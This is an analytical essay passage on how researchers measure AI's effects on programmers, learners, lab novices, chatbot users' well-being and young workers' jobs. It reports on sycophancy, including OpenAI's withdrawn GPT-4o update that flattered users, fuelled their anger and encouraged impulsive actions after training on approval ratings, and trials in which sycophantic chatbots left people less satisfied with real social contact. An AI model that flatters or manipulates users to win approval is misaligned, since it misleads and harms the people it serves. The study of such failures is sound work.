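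Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length. AI would cut the time by 5% on six of them and by 50% on the other four, so the average saving would be 23%. If the programmer holds back the four tasks where AI would help most, the trial will find a saving of 5%. That is correct for the six tasks in the trial, but it misses most of the time AI would save this programmer.

Random assignment cannot correct for tasks that nobody submitted. It also did not ensure a fair comparison between submitted tasks, because some programmers were less likely to finish a task after learning they could not use AI for it. One programmer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. If people abandon the tasks that are slowest by hand, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is. Time had also become harder to measure, because programmers often worked on something else while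 an AI agent was running.

METR concluded that its estimates probably understated the speed-up. That conclusion depends on programmers knowing which tasks AI helps with most, and the first trial gives reason to doubt their judgement. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) provides some evidence that they did know. Across all the data, AI cut task time by 6%. It cut the time by 12% on tasks where the programmers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest.

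This suggests that the programmers were partly right about where AI helped, even if they were poor judges of how much. But TFD reports no margins of error, and its one-hour cut-off was chosen after several were tried, partly because it produced a larger difference. A rough correction for the missing tasks and programmers, deliberately designed to favour a large effect, raised the speed-up from 6% to 20%.

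Programmers may refuse to work without AI even if it doesn't help them. Many in the first trial kept using Cursor even though AI had slowed them down. Whether people refuse because a tool is useful or because they have come to depend on it, the investigator loses the control group. METR considered assigning each programmer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. This would prevent programmers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them would probably refuse to join. METR also suggested shorter trials with higher pay.

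### Today's tools

The 19% slowdown was measured with models released before July 2025, so it does not describe today's tools. By February 2026, METR thought AI was probably speeding programmers up more than it had a year earlier. Since then, researchers have mostly compared one AI tool with another, or users who have more access with users who have less.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot from November 2026 in which everyone used AI. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and asked them all to make the same AI training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants could not hold back tasks, because METR chose the task. But the pilot cannot show how either group would have done without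 AI, and a result from one task may not apply to others.

A US export control directive created a natural experiment on the same model, Fable 5, by cutting off access to it from 12 June to 1 July 2026. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 points lower on a standard coding test. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 of these programmers on GitHub and compared them with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Hua measured the share of proposed code changes that a project accepted within a week. After adjusting for changes in the comparison group, this share was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available than during the ban (−1.4 to +4.3).

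Hua concludes from the share of changes accepted that higher test scores did not lead to more finished work, but that share could hardly have shown an improvement. These programmers already had 93% of their changes accepted before Fable 5 came out. In a sample of about 2,000 changes, 95% of those accepted had been accepted by the person who wrote them. The programmers proposed about five changes a day before, during and after the ban, which is somewhat better evidence that they did not slow down. But a count of changes does not show how large or useful they were, or how many hours they took.

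Faster coding also may not lead to more software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Programmers became more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise by as much. When firms adopted AI agents, colleagues took longer to review the code and sent more of it back for changes. A survey that asked only the people writing the code could miss the reviewers' extra work.

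Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports that social scientists who had already chosen to use coding agents produced more research than those who had not. In March 2026, Anthropic also recruited researchers who did not yet use these agents for a trial, and randomly gave 400 of them two months' access to Claude Code, its own coding agent. After six months they had started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers.

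AI may still account for some of the early adopters' extra output. Many papers take longer than six months, and the trial measured the effect of free access, not the effect of using AI compared with never using it. Of the researchers given access, 42% used AI for data analysis, but so did 35% of the control group. Across Anthropic's whole survey, regular use of coding agents rose from 20% to 40% between March and October. As a technology spreads, more of the control group in a trial like this uses it, so the measured difference between the groups shrinks towards zero even if the technology has a large effect.

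Investigators studying AI companies may have no comparison group that works without AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week METR assessment of Anthropic that used internal records, staff surveys and interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. The 80% figure is even less certain, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI.

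### Better practice, worse learning

AI can improve the work a person does today while leaving them less able to do it alone. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested this with nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey, in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. The trial consisted of four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with one designed to give hints without revealing the answer, and some without AI. All of them then took a test without AI.

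| Compared with pupils who had no AI | Practice problems solved | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% more | No difference |

These figures come from KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot often asked it for the solution and copied it. They did not notice that they were learning less. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that pupils who used AI overestimated how much they had learned.

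A company watching its own logs would have seen pupils solving far more problems, and would probably have called both chatbots a success. It would have been using practice scores as a surrogate, which is an early measurement used in place of a later outcome. These scores gave the wrong direction for one chatbot's effect and greatly exaggerated the benefit of the other. The company could have discovered this only by testing the pupils without AI and comparing them with pupils who had practised without it.

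*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this problem the stock–formation gap. Usage logs cover huge numbers of people but mostly record them using skills they already have, not learning new ones. Trials can measure learning, but only in small groups. The paper argues that present monitoring methods would be unlikely to reveal it if AI were eroding skills on a large scale, though it does not conclude that this is happening.

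### Novices in a laboratory

Experts can misjudge how much AI helps other people as badly as users misjudge how much it helps them. By 2025, AI models were outscoring specialists on written biology tests, which raised fears that the models could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The main outcome was whether a participant completed a set of three core laboratory tasks.

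Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict the result. They included virologists, biosecurity experts and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. These were the median forecasts:

| | Success with internet only | Success with AI as well |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
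| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest off, though there were only 17 of them. After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The actual percentages represent only four people who succeeded with AI and five who succeeded without it, so the trial could not rule out a useful effect. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79 (confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the investigators tracked. In an analysis devised after seeing the data, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and found that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4 (0.74 to 2.62). The trial is strong evidence against the jump to 27% that the median forecaster expected, but weak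 evidence that AI made no difference.

The trial also provides little evidence of what today's models could do for a novice, or what people could do with more practice. METR warns that trials like this may underestimate the danger, because participants can be slow to learn how to use AI well. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to ask what had gone wrong.

Unlike the programmers in METR's first trial, the novices with AI became less convinced between the second week and the eighth that it was helping. Over the same period, participants without AI became more confident that it would have helped them. Failure may have been easier to see in the laboratory. A novice whose experiment fails knows that the AI's advice was not enough, but a programmer who takes 19% longer still ends up with working code.

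## ChatGPT and its users' well-being: logs, trials and a withdrawn update

Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening may find it even harder than a novice in a laboratory to tell whether the chatbot is helping. In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied ChatGPT's effect on its users' well-being by analysing its logs and running a randomized trial.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes both studies. The researchers used automated classifiers to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. They focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud, and compared its heaviest users with a random sample of its users. They also received 4,076 replies to a pop-up survey.

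Emotional use was concentrated in a few people. Among about 6,000 heavy users, most almost never triggered a typical classifier, while a small number triggered it in more than half of their conversations. Conversations became more emotional over time for some users, but for a larger number they stayed the same or became less emotional. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or events in people's lives had caused the increases, because they knew too little about the users.

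*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial in full. The investigators, some of whom worked for OpenAI, asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and a type of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice). Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences. Of the 2,539 people recruited, only 981 completed the study. They were spread fairly evenly over the nine combinations, but the kinds of people who stayed may still have differed between them.

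The two studies' findings on voice differed. In a preliminary sample of 398,707 ordinary conversations, most classifiers detected emotional cues three to ten times as often in voice as in text. A company with only these logs might conclude that talking aloud draws people into emotional conversations. When the investigators assigned people to use voice or text, they found no clear sign of this effect, and text conversations had the most emotional content overall.

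Phang and colleagues infer that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice mode, which would be selection bias. They are probably right, but being assigned voice mode may also affect people differently from choosing it. Nearly 70% of the participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before, and many had to discuss topics they had not picked.

### Heavy use and loneliness

The trial became known for a different finding, that people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier at the end. They also saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. But participants, not the investigators, chose how much to use it, and their daily averages ranged from one minute to 28. Comparing heavy with light users is therefore observational, even though the data come from a randomized trial.

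| Comparison | Did chance decide who was in each group? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Voice or text | Yes, but the analysis adjusts for time spent | Slightly less loneliness and dependence with voice |
| Personal topics or free choice | Yes, with the same adjustment | Slightly more loneliness but less dependence with personal topics |
| More or less daily use | No | More loneliness and dependence, and less contact with people, with more use |
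| End of the month or start | No, because everyone used ChatGPT | Slightly less loneliness and less contact with people at the end |

Adjusting for time spent weakens even the randomized comparisons, because the assigned mode affected how long people used ChatGPT. Those given the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text. Comparing people with equal minutes therefore matches typical users of the engaging voice with unusually keen users of text. If keen users tend to be lonelier, this makes text look worse than it is and could explain some or all of voice's apparent advantage.

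Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues, in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* (2025), argue that the trial does not support claims of harm. They note that the effects were small, average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, and loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it.

One of their arguments is mistaken because it overlooks the adjustment for starting scores. They imagine a very lonely participant whose score falls from 32 to 22 during the month, and suggest that Fang and colleagues' analysis would still associate his heavy use with loneliness because 22 is high. I estimate from the published coefficients that someone who started at 32 would finish at about 30, so finishing at 22 would count in favour of heavy use.

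Their broader objection still holds, because starting scores cannot account for later events, such as a break-up in the second week. However, Ophir and colleagues emphasise that participants were less lonely on average after the study, and the evidence that ChatGPT caused this is no better than the evidence they object to. The study had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues warn that holidays or the season could explain the change. Ophir and colleagues accept that a lack of clear evidence of harm is not evidence of safety.

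### A rate without a comparison

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that in a given week an estimated 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show possible signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT’s responses to mental health concerns*. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so the figure for suicidal planning or intent represents more than a million people a week (Zeff, 2025, *OpenAI says over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*).

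These numbers are large, but they do not show whether ChatGPT causes distress, attracts people who are already distressed or relieves some of their distress. Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone with suicidal plans reveals them to the chatbot. The published rate is then 150 people per 100,000 users, and it fits all of these invented cases:

| Effect of ChatGPT | Users with suicidal plans, per 100,000 | The same users without ChatGPT, per 100,000 | Difference among 800 million users |
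|---|---|---|---|
| Causes some distress | 150 | 120 | 240,000 more people with plans |
| Has no effect, but may attract distressed people | 150 | 150 | None |
| Relieves some distress | 150 | 180 | 240,000 fewer people with plans |

Only the third column differs, and its figures cannot come from logs. Figures for the general population could not fill it either, because ChatGPT's users may differ from other people. The rate would also rise if an update made users more willing to confide in ChatGPT.

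OpenAI published the estimates alongside a change to the model. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts reduced undesirable replies by 65–80%. That figure describes the model's replies and doesn't show how much better users fared. The distress rates are still useful for deciding how much effort to put into those replies, since a bad reply to a suicidal user could be dangerous whatever caused the distress.

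A trial at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, shows how a rate can mislead without a comparison group. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes how 2,302 people in the UK were randomly assigned to talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, either about a problem with their health, career or relationships, or about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 6–8% had developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, and the rate was much the same in both groups. If the trial had followed only the people who received advice, their worse symptoms might have looked like harm from the advice.

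In the same trial, Luettgau and colleagues found no difference in well-being between the randomly assigned groups at the follow-up. About 75% of those who discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, and their well-being improved more than that of people who had not. This is a misleading sign of benefit, because the same was true in the hobby group, where the advice had nothing to do with personal problems. People who act on suggestions may simply be more motivated to change their lives.

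That comparison cannot show whether talking to a chatbot is better than not talking to one, because both groups used one. The investigators also filtered out potentially harmful replies, so they tested a safer system than the ordinary one, although only about 1% of participants would have seen such a reply without the filter.

### Feeling good now, feeling better later

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, because a single conversation poorly represents months of companionship. They altered the model's internal activity to make it warmer or colder, and randomly assigned people to five versions. The warmer versions' replies included jokes, claims to have feelings and attempts to build a relationship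 with the user.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) studied sycophancy, defined as actively affirming a user's views. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal topics every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or were given no chatbot. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute worked on both studies.

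| Trial and comparison | Reaction to the conversations | Later outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues: warm or cold model | Warm model 11 points more engaging out of 100 at first, 4 points by the twentieth session | No detectable difference in emotional or social health after four weeks |
| Luettgau and colleagues: personal problem or hobbies | Well-being slightly lower just after discussing a problem | No detectable difference after two to three weeks |
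| Ibrahim and colleagues: sycophantic or neutral chatbot | Users felt better and more understood with the sycophantic chatbot | Satisfaction with real social contact over three weeks was 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 |

In all of these trials, people's immediate reactions were poor predictors of their later well-being. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, people given a warm model also became more attached to it. They reported more sadness when conversations ended and more interest in future AI companionship, even as they found the model less engaging. A company that counted returning users could mistake this attachment for evidence that the model was good for them.

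The lack of a health benefit is fairly convincing, because the 95% confidence interval for emotional health was only −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. People assigned to emotional topics ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than those assigned to politics. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the political conversations did some good and the emotional ones had no effect. They base this on a comparison with 1,506 people who had only one conversation, but people were not randomly assigned between the two studies, so this explanation is less certain than the difference itself.

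The sycophancy result is small too. Ibrahim and colleagues found a change in how satisfying people found their time with others, but not in how much time they spent with them. They had planned the satisfaction measure in advance but labelled it exploratory, so another trial should confirm the result before anyone relies on it.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which AI companions temporarily relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a human stranger did. In another trial, texting a human peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting an AI companion did, although the peers had met briefly beforehand.

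*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) reports a longer-lasting benefit from one session with a chatbot designed for people who had just separated. A month later, distress had fallen by 9.8 points among those who had used it and by 7.3 points in the control group. About three-quarters of the fall would therefore probably have happened anyway, but without a control group, researchers would have attributed all of it to the chatbot. The 2.5-point difference comes from an exploratory analysis of the 173 people who replied after a month.

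*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. People whose friendships were already fading may have turned to the chatbot more, so this finding does not establish whether the companionship or the loss of contact came first.

### Taking ChatGPT away

The OpenAI and MIT trial had no group without AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) created one in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* by randomly assigning 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. They installed a browser extension that blocked more than 30 assistants. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, not for company.

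Those who stopped using ChatGPT for two weeks became less lonely than the control group, by 0.10 standard deviations (p = 0.03). At that difference, the average person who stopped would be less lonely than about 54% of the control group. They also saw more people in person, and some said they asked friends or colleagues questions they would normally have asked ChatGPT. Their mood and general well-being did not detectably change.

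This is better evidence that ordinary ChatGPT use can increase loneliness than the correlation in the earlier trial, but it has weaknesses. Participants knew what they had given up, and may have made an effort to see people or reported what they thought the investigators expected. More people dropped out of the control group (26%) than out of the group that stopped for two weeks (14%). Zhao and colleagues adjusted for this and got similar results, but they could adjust only for differences they had recorded. They also enrolled only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded those most attached to it.

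In the trial, the benefit of stopping ChatGPT did not vary detectably with daily use, though it was larger for people who had been using ChatGPT for longer. If each extra hour made people lonelier, the heaviest users should have benefited most, so the trial gives little support to the idea that heavy use is the problem. However, daily use was self-reported, and all participants used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, so the trial provides little evidence about very light users.

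### An update that passed its A/B test

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic. According to the company's own account, which lennxa reproduces in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

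The update looked good in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model's answers before release, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release tested for sycophancy. After the release, users complained that ChatGPT had become fawning, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

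Nothing in this account suggests random assignment failed. The A/B tests may well have correctly measured that users liked the update. In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. A larger A/B test would have measured the same preference more precisely, making OpenAI even more confident in a bad update.

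The test was also a poor check on the training, because a model that has learned to win approval is likely to do well in a test of whether users approve. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

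An experiment can detect only the harms its researchers measure. OpenAI could have kept the same two randomly assigned groups and scored a sample of replies from each for unjustified agreement, which would probably have revealed the problem before release. Finding out whether the update damaged people's relationships would have taken weeks of surveys, and even a four-week trial might have missed harms that develop more slowly.

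Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust its tests over its expert testers. techyes' *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong* quotes the company agreeing that it should have listened to them more closely. This mistake is easier to see in hindsight. Vague unease is a useful warning only if testers seldom feel it about updates that turn out well. But a company can use it to decide what to measure next, and here a few days of checking what had bothered the testers could have kept the update from reaching millions of users.

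Users recognised the update's flattery at once because it was so absurd, and their complaints exposed the problem. They might have missed a milder version, or even praised it, since many people in the experiment preferred the sycophantic chatbot.

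## Jobs for young workers: attributing a national trend to AI

People who used the flattering version of ChatGPT could see the flattery and complain about it. A graduate who cannot find work is usually not told why, and cannot tell whether an employer bought AI instead, chose someone more experienced or never filled the post. If AI is reducing the number of jobs for young people, the harm may be visible only in national statistics, where it is hard to separate from the effects of other changes in the economy.

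The best-known American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a company that runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million workers in total. Its main sample is a fixed set of these firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. It found no general loss of jobs, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. Older workers had no comparable gap.

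### Where the 19% comes from

An AI exposure index scores how far AI could do or speed up an occupation's tasks, so an occupation can score highly even if nobody in it uses AI. The main index in the ADP study comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2024), by Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, and starts from a US government list of the tasks in each occupation. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least halve the time it takes, 0.5 if that would require extra software built around the model, and 0 otherwise. The occupation's score is roughly the average. For example, if a bookkeeper has ten tasks, and four score 1, four score 0.5 and two score 0, the occupation scores 0.6. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a version in which GPT-4 rated the tasks.

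Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked occupations by this score, divided them into five groups, and compared the top two groups with the bottom three. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. For every 100 young workers in exposed jobs at the start, there were 89 at the end, and there would have been 110 if those jobs had grown like the rest:

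shortfall = 1 − 0.89/1.10 = 19%.

This description is correct whatever caused the gap. The gap is the effect of AI only if, without AI, jobs for young software developers would have grown as fast as jobs for young cleaners and builders.

The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a gap of 13%, using a regression that removed shocks affecting a whole firm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now prefer the simpler measure because it needs no modelling choices. By that measure the gap was already 15% in July 2025. The new figure is easier to check, but it includes the effects of firm-level shocks, and the results that remove those shocks have become more sensitive to how the researchers process the data.

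### What could weaken the result

Brynjolfsson and colleagues write in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary for general readers, that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI caused the gap.

Education accounts for part of the gap in young workers' employment between the occupations most and least exposed to AI. At firms tracked from 2018, their employment grew by 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halved the gap to 9 points. Also adjusting for remote work and interest rates reduced it to 8 points, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way.

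Whether to adjust for education depends on why education matters. If AI mainly replaces knowledge that people learn from textbooks, its effect should appear in graduate jobs, and adjusting for education removes part of what the researchers want to measure. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared for work, the same adjustment removes confounding. Researchers can learn little from the data about which explanation is right, because graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

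The gap is also much smaller in the national American Community Survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the most and least exposed fifths differed by 2.2 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP data. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services but not on education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in exposed jobs.

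A recent change in the survey's weights may explain part of the disagreement. But ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, and a fixed set of firms leaves out any that started later. If young programmers moved from large companies to new start-ups, the ADP sample would show a job loss that had not occurred nationally.

Some of the evidence points towards AI. Anthropic's published data on how people use its Claude models distinguish handing a task to the model from working on it with the model. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people often handed tasks over, and this relationship was weaker in each older age group up to 40. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern. But it is a correlation, and junior work that is easy to hand to a model may also be easy to outsource or postpone.

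### Remote work as a rival explanation

Working from home spread shortly before ChatGPT did. In *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, a 2026 post for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Emanuel and two co-authors estimated that remote work explains 64% of the rise in unemployment among young American graduates. Their unemployment rate averaged 3.1% in 2017–19 and 3.7% in 2022–25, while the rate for older graduates fell slightly. The rise came from jobs people can do from home, such as software engineering. In on-site jobs, such as mechanical engineering, young graduates fared worse in 2020 but soon recovered.

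Emanuel's team also studied a large company, where staff who worked apart from their colleagues got less feedback, and the youngest lost the most feedback. While its offices were closed, the company hired fewer inexperienced people. After reopening, it went back to hiring them, but not for teams spread across several locations. This is good evidence that remote work can reduce junior hiring, at least at one firm.

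It is weaker evidence for the 64% figure, which is a rough calculation. The team appears to have credited remote work with the whole extra rise in jobs that people can do remotely. Most of those jobs are also exposed to AI, and only two are in the least exposed fifth of occupations. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) makes the same connection in France, where junior hiring for office jobs has fallen by 28%.

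Separating the effects of AI and remote work requires occupations where high AI exposure and the ability to work from home don't go together. Bank tellers and receptionists have high AI exposure but work on site, while family therapists can work remotely and have relatively low exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment grew more slowly in more exposed occupations whether or not the job could be done from home. Adjusting for remote work reduced the difference only from 18 points to 15.

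But Lambert and Schindler, two economists who supplied one of the study's measures of remote work, had used online professional profiles and job advertisements and found that a similar adjustment greatly weakened the link with AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed that method as closely as they could with payroll records, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The unresolved disagreement therefore seems to come from the data or from how each team identified junior workers.

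Other shocks arrived at about the same time. American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, and a pandemic hiring boom at technology firms was ending. Leaving out technology firms barely changes the ADP result, so the end of that boom cannot be the main explanation. A general slowdown could still matter. EPI, an American think tank, reports in *Class of 2026* that unemployment has risen over three years for young people without degrees as well as for graduates, and takes this as a sign that AI is not the driver. The rise in both groups suggests a common cause, but AI could have made matters even worse for graduates.

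### Looking for a rise in unemployment

If young people are losing access to jobs exposed to AI, their unemployment rate might rise. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, checked this with the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey used to calculate the official US unemployment rate. They studied graduates aged 22 to 25 who had left education, and focused on June to August, when new graduates enter the job market and unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year.

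Unemployment among young graduates was not significantly higher in summer 2026 than in the previous four summers. It also had not risen significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Official figures leave out people who want a job but have not looked for one recently. Fairlie and Wu added them, which raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but they still found no significant increase in 2026. They did find some evidence of a link between unemployment and remote work.

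This result and the 19% gap can both be true. If a graduate who would have become a junior marketer takes a café job instead, an exposed occupation has one fewer worker, but the graduate is not unemployed. The comparison with earlier summers also limits what Fairlie and Wu could detect. If AI had been gradually reducing junior hiring since 2023, three of their four comparison years would already include some of its effect.

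### Workplaces that adopted AI and workplaces that did not

An exposure index measures what AI could do, so it may count an office that doesn't use AI as exposed and miss an unusual firm that uses AI for everything. Suppose firms that adopt AI cut young people's jobs by 10%, and that 60% of firms in exposed occupations adopt it, compared with 20% elsewhere. Young people's employment then falls by 6% in the exposed occupations and 2% in the others, so a comparison based on exposure finds a gap of only 4 points.

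Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, measured adoption directly by surveying Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists and office clerks. The 2024 survey had 25,000 responses from 7,000 workplaces. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to official monthly records of everyone's jobs, hours and earnings, up to December 2024.

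Humlum and Vestergaard's earnings results show why records from before the technology arrived are so valuable. Workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than similar workers who had neither used chatbots nor been encouraged to. The whole gap existed before ChatGPT came out, so it was selection bias, but someone with data only from 2024 might have concluded that chatbots raise pay. When Humlum and Vestergaard compared each group with its own past, they found no effect on earnings and could rule out an average effect larger than 2%.

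Denmark had also seen a fall in early-career jobs in several exposed occupations, but the share of young workers did not fall faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. The largest extra fall compatible with the data is a third of a percentage point at the 43% of workplaces that encouraged chatbots, which would lower the overall share by about 0.14 points. The actual fall was about 0.6 points, so direct adoption could explain at most about a quarter of it.

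This is strong evidence that adopting firms did not behave very differently from other firms. It is weaker evidence about AI's overall effect, because about 40% of workers had used chatbots even at workplaces that did nothing to promote them. The data also stop at the end of 2024, before AI agents could take on much longer tasks.

Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues reported a similar combination in France in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France. Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts this at 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from other firms in total employment.

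Fewer people were also leaving their jobs, which helps explain how hiring can fall while employment does not. A firm with 100 employees that loses 15 and hires 15 each year stays at 100. If only 10 leave and it hires 10, it still has 100 employees but has hired five fewer people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues likewise found that the American gap came from reduced hiring, with no sign of increased departures.

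MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports on a Statistics Canada study. Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). This is compatible with the French result, since the two countries may have had different slowdowns or adopted AI at different speeds.

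| Study | Outcome | Comparison | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Number of young people employed at ADP's clients | Less exposed occupations | November 2022 to June 2026 | 19% shortfall |
| Emanuel | Unemployment of young US graduates | Older graduates, and jobs that require being on site | 2017–19 to 2022–24 | Remote work explains 64% of the rise |
| Fairlie and Wu | Unemployment of recent US graduates | Earlier summers, older graduates and young non-graduates | Summers of 2022 to 2026 | No significant rise in 2026 |
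| Humlum and Vestergaard | Hours and share of young workers at Danish workplaces | Workplaces that did not encourage chatbots | Up to December 2024 | No difference |
| Bergeaud and colleagues | Permanent hiring of young people in France | Less exposed occupations | Since late 2022 | Larger fall in exposed occupations |

All of these can be correct descriptions, because each row has a different outcome or comparison. Even the unemployment rate of young American graduates depends on which graduates are counted. SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, gives 5.6% for new graduates in early 2026, well above Emanuel's average for graduates under 29. The results conflict only when someone treats one of them as the effect of AI on young people's jobs.

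### When the trend began before the technology

Most of these studies use some form of difference-in-differences, the method that researchers applied to Italy's ban on ChatGPT. An invented labour market shows how it can go wrong:

| Young workers, in thousands | November 2020 | November 2022 | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupations | 108 | 100 | 92 |
| Other occupations | 96 | 100 | 104 |

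Taking the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 as the start, the estimate for the next two years is

(92 − 100) − (104 − 100) = −12.

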